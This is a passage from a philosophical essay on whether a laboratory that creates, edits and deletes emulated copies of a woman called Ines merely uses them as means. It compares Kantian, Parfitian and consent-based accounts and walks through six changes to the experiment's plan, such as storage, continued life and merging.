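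Whether an exceptionless rule against using people merely as means is believable depends largely on how much it forbids. If mere use is any use that a person cannot stop by refusing, the rule forbids a man to escape two muggers by shoving one into the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests an exception for people who are preventing mere use. It also mentions using one person to save a million from a nuclear disaster, which many people would allow too, but which needs a different exception. On Parfit's account, someone who kills one person to prevent such a disaster, but would have preferred to kill himself instead, does not treat her merely as a means. An absolute rule is easier to accept on his account because so few acts count as mere use.

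The pro tanto reading does not help the laboratory much with the seven copies. If scores vary equally among edited and unedited copies, with standard deviation *s*, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' average scores is *s*√(1/90 + 1/10), or about 0.333*s*. If all seven who leave are edited copies, it rises by roughly 0.4 per cent to *s*√(1/83 + 1/10), or about 0.335*s*. Losing seven of the ten controls would raise it by about three-quarters, but the staff could look for willing replacements. They might also worry that the copies who leave are those the edit affected most, which would bias the results. But they would still have those copies' scores from the first two hours, and could ask them why they wanted to stop.

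Even when a moral reason is outweighed, it usually leaves a duty to make amends. If I break your window to reach a fire extinguisher, I do nothing wrong, but I should apologise and pay for the glass. If an emergency ever justified keeping a copy at a test, the laboratory would owe her something afterwards. Deleting her at five o'clock would remove the only person to whom it could make amends. So a laboratory that justifies the third hour by citing outweighing reasons has an extra reason not to delete her.

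### The lesser evil

Bradley and Saad consider how OpenMind, the company that makes Emma, might defend mistreating her as the lesser evil. It could argue that treating her well would slow it down, letting less scrupulous rivals capture the market and treat emulations far worse. It could also argue that ethical treatment would risk letting unsafe emulations take power from humanity, or that delay would harm civilisation more than mistreating Emma harms her kind. Ines's laboratory has no dangerous emulations to contain, but it could point to a harsher rival, or to people with dementia who cannot wait.

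Bradley and Saad reply that many historical atrocities resulted from harming outsiders to promote the interests of a favoured group. In other areas we set an extremely high bar for harming some individuals to possibly benefit others, so they think we should by default be sceptical of claims that such harm is justified. Some of these claims may still be true, but we have reason to distrust a laboratory that weighs its own research against the lives of people who cannot vote or leave.

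Bradley and Saad also think that the appeal to rivals is self-fulfilling. If every company mistreats its emulations because it fears that others will, together they create the race that each uses as an excuse. A single laboratory can object that refusing to mistreat its emulations would not stop its rivals from mistreating theirs, and it may be right. Bradley and Saad concede that their point may not be decisive, because the ethics of technological races is difficult, but they add that a front runner such as OpenMind has a special burden not to contribute to a dangerous race.

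Bradley and Saad do not claim that such treatment is unjustifiable in principle, so their answer is compatible with the pro tanto reading but not with Kant's. Anyone who appeals to a greater good also has to show that each harm serves it. People with dementia may benefit from the copies' answers, but they gain nothing directly from the copies' deletion.

### What a critic would use instead

Parfit would judge the experiment by his Harm Principle, under which it is wrong to harm people without their consent unless doing so is the only way to achieve some good aim and the harm is not too great, given how good the aim is. By this standard, the two laboratories are equally right or wrong. If deletion is a serious harm, they both wrong every copy who has not agreed to it, because each laboratory could have stored its copies and still kept its results. We don't have to decide whether deletion is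 part of the use that produced the results, or whether starting a copy counts as using her.

The principle is less helpful in the case of the reluctant copy's third hour. An extra hour of dull tests does her little harm, and Parfit notes that even Judith Thomson, who thinks people have absolute rights against being killed or seriously injured, would let us bruise someone's leg to save a life. But it seems wrong to hold a research subject who has asked to leave, even if she is only bored. To explain this, a critic has to give refusal a weight of its own, even when the harm is small.

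Parfit's own principle about consent does not reliably protect copies. It forbids treating people in ways to which they could not *rationally* consent, whether or not they actually consent. Suppose rescuers can save either your leg or a stranger's life. Parfit thinks you could rationally agree to lose the leg, but a young stranger with a good life ahead of her could not rationally agree to die to save it. By the same reasoning, a copy could hardly have sufficient reason to give up decades of life to save the laboratory some disk space. But when the stakes for others are high enough, her actual refusal no longer protects her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a surgeon could meet Parfit's condition while taking a healthy man's organs to save five patients, even if the man was begging for his life. Kleingeld finds no support for the principle in Kant, who condemned theft without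 asking whether the victim could rationally have agreed to it.

So a critic must consider actual consent as well as harm, and needs a way to weigh the considerations that remain. Scanlon's contractualism, his general theory of right and wrong, offers one because it compares individuals' objections one at a time. On this theory, a copy's objection to deletion is as strong when there are 99 others like her as it would be if she were alone. It is weighed against the objection of whoever would pay for her storage. Her objection might lose if nobody could pay without giving up something comparable to a life, but not if deleting her were merely convenient. Her objection to the third hour is weaker, though it competes only with a patient's interest in slightly more precise results.

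Most people, however, would want a distinction that these tests leave out. Suppose a fire leaves a laboratory with enough power to keep either one copy running or five others. If the staff save the five, the one copy dies, but few would blame them. Now suppose all six have power, but a fault is about to destroy the five, and the staff can repair it only by taking the sixth copy apart against her will. Again one copy dies and five survive, yet many people would object. Parfit discusses two similar cases. In one, a lifeboat can reach either one person or five. In the other, somebody could stop a runaway train by dropping a woman in front of it. He grants that killing her as a means may be wrong, but denies that this is because the killer treats her merely as a means. His Harm Principle concerns only whether the harm is necessary and proportionate, so it does not explain why taking the sixth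 copy apart would be worse than letting the one copy lose power. Anyone who thinks it is worse has a reason to keep some rule against using people, even if Kant's wording needs revising.

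## What an experiment would need for its copies not to be merely used

A laboratory director planning an experiment on copies needs to know what would be enough to avoid merely using them. The obvious suggestion is their voluntary, informed consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, consent is voluntary only if nobody coerces the person into giving it, and informed only if she understands how she will be used and for what purpose.

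### Consent on unfair terms

A case that Nancy Davis described in 1984 casts doubt on this suggestion. A mother of modest means cannot afford good schools for her children. A rich man offers to pay for them if she becomes his personal slave, and she agrees, knowing exactly what he wants. If coercing someone means threatening to make her worse off than if the two had never dealt with each other, he doesn't coerce her, because refusing would leave her no worse off. Yet it is hard to believe that he isn't merely using her. O'Neill's test does not explain why, since the mother could have prevented the arrangement by saying no.

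A defender of consent can answer that the mother's consent doesn't last. Once she is a slave she cannot quit, so from the second day the man uses her whether she agrees or not. But suppose he lets her leave whenever she likes, and stops paying the school fees if she does. She knows the facts and is free to go, but he still seems to be using unfair terms to take advantage of her children's need.

The laboratory could treat its copies much the same way. Suppose it offers each copy a long life as software if she finishes the test, and deletes any copy who leaves early. Nearly all would finish. Whether the offer coerces them depends on what we compare it with. If a copy had never had anything to do with the laboratory, she would not exist, so on the definition above even a threat to delete her would probably not be coercion. This gives us good reason to compare the offer instead with what the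 laboratory owes her now that she is running. If it owes her a chance to keep running, "finish or we delete you" is a threat, and her agreement is not voluntary.

Fair pay would improve the copies' terms. Bradley and Saad count unpaid labour among the wrongs OpenMind does to Emma. But a copy who will be deleted by five o'clock has no use for wages, so the laboratory can hardly pay her fairly unless it also gives her time to spend the money.

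### What the staff could reasonably believe

A copy may also seem to consent when she does not. She might dislike the plan but suspect that the staff delete difficult copies first, and so agree so cheerfully that nobody could tell. On a patient-focused account, which concerns the person used, the laboratory merely uses her because she has not freely agreed. On an agent-focused account, it does not merely use her if the staff could reasonably believe that she had freely agreed. Roughly, a belief is reasonable in this sense if it is justifiable given the believer's situation, including his upbringing and the limits of his understanding.

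In the opposite case, a salesman threatens his office manager to get sales leads, but she thinks he is joking and gives them to him freely. He has every reason to think he has forced her. He is therefore cleared of merely using her on a patient-focused account based on consent, but not on an agent-focused one.

The agent-focused account is more useful for writing a protocol, since the staff can act only on what they have reason to believe. But they have to meet a high standard, because they know that every copy depends on them for her existence, and they can investigate her answer in ways that no hospital can, such as by looking for signs of fear in her simulated neurons. But Bradley and Saad count the constant monitoring of Emma's thoughts as another wrong, so the staff would need the copy's permission to look. A frightened copy might give that permission for the same reason she agreed to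 the test.

If she later admits that she was afraid, the patient-focused account explains why the staff owe her something even though they could not have known.

### Six changes to the plan

In the harshest version of the experiment, the staff tell the copies nothing, make all of them finish, and delete them at five o'clock. The director then improves the plan one step at a time, keeping each improvement unless a later one replaces it. We assume that whatever the laboratory does with a copy at five is part of its use of her.

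The director's first change is to start every copy unedited and tell her the whole plan before anyone alters her. O'Neill and Korsgaard would still say that the laboratory merely uses her, because knowing about the test doesn't let her prevent it. Kleingeld's verdict also stays the same, because the laboratory would still go ahead without her consent. Fahmy's verdict changes for the copies who agree, because a copy who knows the terms can release the laboratory from its duty not to test her. On the version of end-sharing based on practical irrationality, the verdict still depends on which plans a copy would give up if she knew the facts, but the laboratory can now ask her instead of guessing.

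Next, the director lets any copy stop, either before the edit or during the test. All these accounts now permit the testing, though Kleingeld's only if the laboratory would still let copies stop when that meant losing data it badly wanted. But a copy who stops at four is still deleted at five. She can't refuse the deletion, so on the consent accounts the laboratory still merely uses her when it deletes her.

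The director then replaces deletion with storage, so at five o'clock the staff halt each copy and save her current state. This matters most to Fahmy, who objected to deleting a willing copy on the grounds that consent cannot remove the duty not to kill. Halting someone who could be restarted is more like anaesthetising her than killing her. But if nobody ever restarts her, she loses as much of her future as she would by deletion. A hospital that kept a healthy woman unconscious until she died could not defend itself by saying it had only sedated her. Storage therefore answers Fahmy's objection only if there is a real prospect of revival. O'Neill and Kleingeld would not change their verdicts, because a copy who wants to stay awake still has no say.

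Bradley and Saad's doubts about backups apply only partly to this step. Saving backups of Emma would mean creating more of her and deciding when to save each one. Ines's laboratory would create nobody new, because it would be halting a copy who already exists, and the time to save her is when she stops. But Bradley and Saad also worry that somebody might eventually destroy the backups, and that worry applies in full. The laboratory could lose its funding, or a new director could need the disks, and a halted copy cannot object. To make a credible promise of storage, the laboratory would need to set money aside and give somebody outside it the power to enforce the promise.

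The fourth version replaces storage with a continued life. The laboratory or another institution will keep running any copy who wants it, whether or not she finished the test. She can now refuse everything, including the halt at five, and if the laboratory respects her answer on principle, no objection remains under the consent accounts. Those accounts would even permit the laboratory to delete a copy who could have gone on but preferred to end, though Fahmy's account would not if deletion kills her.

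To give its copies a continued life, the laboratory would have to do more than keep them powered. In a 2013 talk, reported in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Anders Sandberg asked whether an emulation has a right to run in real time, so that it can deal properly with the rest of society. The laboratory would be tempted to run its copies slowly to save computing power. At a hundredth of natural speed, a copy would live through six months while her brother aged fifty years. Sandberg has also asked whether copies start with equal shares of the original's property and how a state should allot votes when people can copy themselves cheaply. Bradley and Saad think Emma is wronged by being unable to leave her company's computers, vote or own anything. If the laboratory kept a copy running for forty years under those conditions, she could fairly call herself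 a prisoner.

Fifth, instead of keeping the copies running, the laboratory might merge their memories back into Ines. Nobody knows how to write an afternoon into a living brain without damaging what is already there. If the staff could do it, a copy might reasonably look forward to Ines's dinner, because someone who remembered the copy's afternoon would be there to eat it. Bradley and Saad allow that persons may survive fission, fusion and memory erasure, unlike the copies of Emma, whom the company deletes without leaving any remnant. Two people with very different characters might each lose a good deal by fusing, but Ines and her copy differ by only three hours.

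Merging would also leave someone who could complain. If the staff had kept the reluctant copy at her test, Ines would go home remembering that she had asked to leave and been ignored, and the staff could apologise to her. But Ines would have to agree to the merger as well as the copying, because a hundred complete sets of memories would leave her remembering 300 hours of tests and being told a hundred times that she was a copy. A copy who would rather go on separately has the same complaint about a compulsory merger as about a compulsory halt. And if survival requires the same brain or the same running program to continue, the merger gives Ines some new memories and ends the copy.

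Finally, the director permits only reversible edits. Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* quotes a prediction that experimental alterations would leave most emulations "cognitively impaired or mentally ill", though a few might become more productive. The technicians can easily keep a file of the unedited brain, but restoring it would erase the copy's memory of the afternoon along with the edit, which amounts to deleting her and restarting her from the scan. To reverse the edit properly, they would have to remove it without removing anything she has learned since. Even then, they could not undo any distress she felt in the meantime.

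O'Neill and Kleingeld have no special objection to permanent edits, provided that the copy can refuse them. A Kantian who thinks that consent does not permit serious damage to one's own powers of reason would have such an objection, and Bradley and Saad hold that OpenMind wrongs Emma by limiting her capacities for reasons that do not benefit her. On the end-sharing account, a permanent loss of working memory could defeat plans that a copy would refuse to give up, such as learning Portuguese. Making the edits reversible would help little by itself, because if the laboratory deletes a copy at five without first removing the edit, she still spends the rest of her life with an impaired memory.

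The table shows how each change affects the verdict. "The ending" means whatever the laboratory does with a copy at five.

| Change | End-sharing as practical irrationality | Prevented choice (Korsgaard) and possible consent (O'Neill) | Actual consent (Kleingeld) | Violated duties (Fahmy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every copy knows the facts | No change, but the laboratory learns what she would give up | No change | No change | Permits testing those who agree |
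| A request to stop ends the test | Permits the testing | Permits the testing | Permits the testing, if the rule is a matter of principle | Permits the testing |
| Storage instead of deletion | Permits the ending if a restart saves the plans she would not give up | No change | No change | Permits the ending for those who agree, if revival is a real prospect |
| Continued life for any copy who wants it | Permits the ending | Permits the ending | Permits the ending, if the offer is a matter of principle | Permits the ending, unless a copy chooses deletion and deletion is killing |
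| Merging instead of continued life | Permits the ending if her plans survive in Ines | Permits the ending only if she can refuse | Permits the ending only if it depends on her consent | Permits the ending for those who agree, if they survive it |
| Only reversible edits | Permits edits that would otherwise defeat her plans | No change | No change | Permits the edits she accepts, if consent cannot cover lasting damage |

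The table has no column for Parfit's and Audi's accounts because they depend on the staff's attitude. A laboratory could make any of these changes out of concern for the copies or merely to avoid a scandal. Kavka's revised imperative, which forbids treating the creation of a person merely as a means, also depends on motive. A laboratory that paid for its copies' future would satisfy it only if the staff also wanted the copies to have that future for the copies' own sakes.

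### Where the views divide

Telling the copies the facts has so little effect in the two consent columns because O'Neill and Kleingeld care about what the laboratory would have done if a willing copy had refused, while Fahmy cares about what it did to her. John Locke imagined a man who wakes in a locked room with someone he has longed to see, and gladly stays without ever trying the door. If whoever locked the door still wronged him, the laboratory can wrong a copy who never wants to leave. Fahmy's approach looks better if the lock wronged him only once he tried to get out. It is easier to establish whether a particular laboratory would have let a copy stop, since its written rules and its treatment of the first copy who asks to stop would show this.

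Fahmy and the consent theorists also disagree about a copy who could go on living but asks the staff to delete her. Surgeons will not take the heart of a healthy father who begs them to give it to his child. Perhaps they refuse only because such a man may be confused or under pressure, and because a system that allowed it would make mistakes. In that case, questioning a copy patiently over several weeks might remove the objection. But if they refuse because nobody may destroy a reasoning being as a means to benefit someone else, no amount of questioning would help. To decide between these explanations, we would have to judge whether taking the father's heart would still be wrong if we had no doubt that he was thinking clearly and free from pressure.

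Whether storage or merging preserves a copy is partly a technical matter. Experiments could show whether a halted copy restarts without loss, and whether Ines, after the merger, can recall an afternoon that only her copy spent in the laboratory. But they could not show that the copy survived the merger, because someone who thinks she did and someone who thinks she died and Ines inherited her memories would both expect Ines to report remembering the tests. Only an argument about identity could settle that disagreement, if anything can.

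Another dispute is about what a laboratory owes a person it has made. If starting her was a gift, anything she receives after five o'clock is generosity, and the laboratory may attach conditions to it. If starting her made the laboratory responsible for her, as Kant thought parents were for their children, it may not bargain with her future. The laboratory could at least find out how much its bargaining matters by guaranteeing every copy a future before mentioning the test, and then counting how many volunteer. If nearly all of them did, that would be good evidence that Ines's copies take part because they believe in the research. If few did, the high rate of agreement under the earlier terms came mostly from fear of deletion.

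### Proposed safeguards

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) generally advises assuming that an emulation of an animal or person could have the same mental properties as the original, and treating it accordingly. In a passage that BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes, he argues that if we may not pull the plug on a biological human in a certain condition, we may not do so to a human emulation in that condition either. We might then have to support many emulation "patients" who need considerable resources, teach researchers nothing more and have no realistic chance of a cure.

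Many of these patients would come from the early stages of the work. Sandberg told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that flawed scans could produce brain-damaged emulations whom we would have a duty to look after. He was unsure whether scientists could store them while trying to make a better version. Koene worries about developers who discard such emulations. Consent rules do little to protect these emulations because, as Sandberg pointed out in his talk, a badly damaged one may be unable to express its wishes. A laboratory that treats every copy of Ines impeccably might therefore still have seriously wronged the emulations it made before the first copy worked.

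Sandberg leaves open whether an emulation may volunteer for a very painful or even lethal experiment if the staff will then delete it and restore a backup. Present attitudes to self-experimentation count against allowing this, on the ground that some things are never acceptable for the sake of science, but he notes that opinions about acceptable suffering and risk have changed. He suggests that emulations might undergo "partial deaths", in which they lose only what has happened since the last backup, and that these do not seem as bad as ordinary death. A restored volunteer would be better off than Ines's copies, whom the laboratory never restarts. But the proposal depends on the restored emulation being the one who volunteered, and people who regard deletion as killing deny that it is.

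The Gizmodo article proposes that conscious emulations have a right not to be shut down or have their source code manipulated against their will, and a right to copy themselves or decline to. It also proposes a right "to not be experimented upon", but without the condition "against their will". Taken literally, that would stop the willing copy from volunteering, though Ines could still join any ordinary drug trial. The right to copy oneself causes a different problem, since a copy with a guaranteed future could create a hundred more people who would also have a claim to a future.

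*Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) recommends legal and ethical standards for how closely an emulation must match the original, with a minimum set of standard tests. Small errors in reconstructing the synapses could erase or distort memories, and designers will be tempted to accept some errors because accuracy takes computing time. The same tests could help to show whether the laboratory had reversed an edit. Staff would test each copy before the edit and after its removal, then compare any change with that of unedited copies who took the same tests, because practice alone can change the results. But an emulation has to be running to take a test, so by the time the results reveal damage, the laboratory may already have a damaged person who needs care.

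The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit organisation that promotes research on emulation, was still developing a more general ethics framework in December 2025, according to its newsletter, *Carboncopies Connect* (2025). The framework is meant to cover researchers' responsibilities over time, fair access and informed consent for patients, the possible outcomes of the technology and its effects on society. These topics suit a person who hopes to continue her own life as an emulation. The newsletter's outline lists informed consent only for patients and does not mention copies whom a laboratory starts in order to study them. The foundation's *Ethics of Whole Brain Emulation* page announces a panel discussion that Sandberg will moderate. It also has a form for registering ethical concerns, which the foundation's ethics team will review. Anyone can use the form, but a copy of Ines would need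 the laboratory to give her an internet connection.
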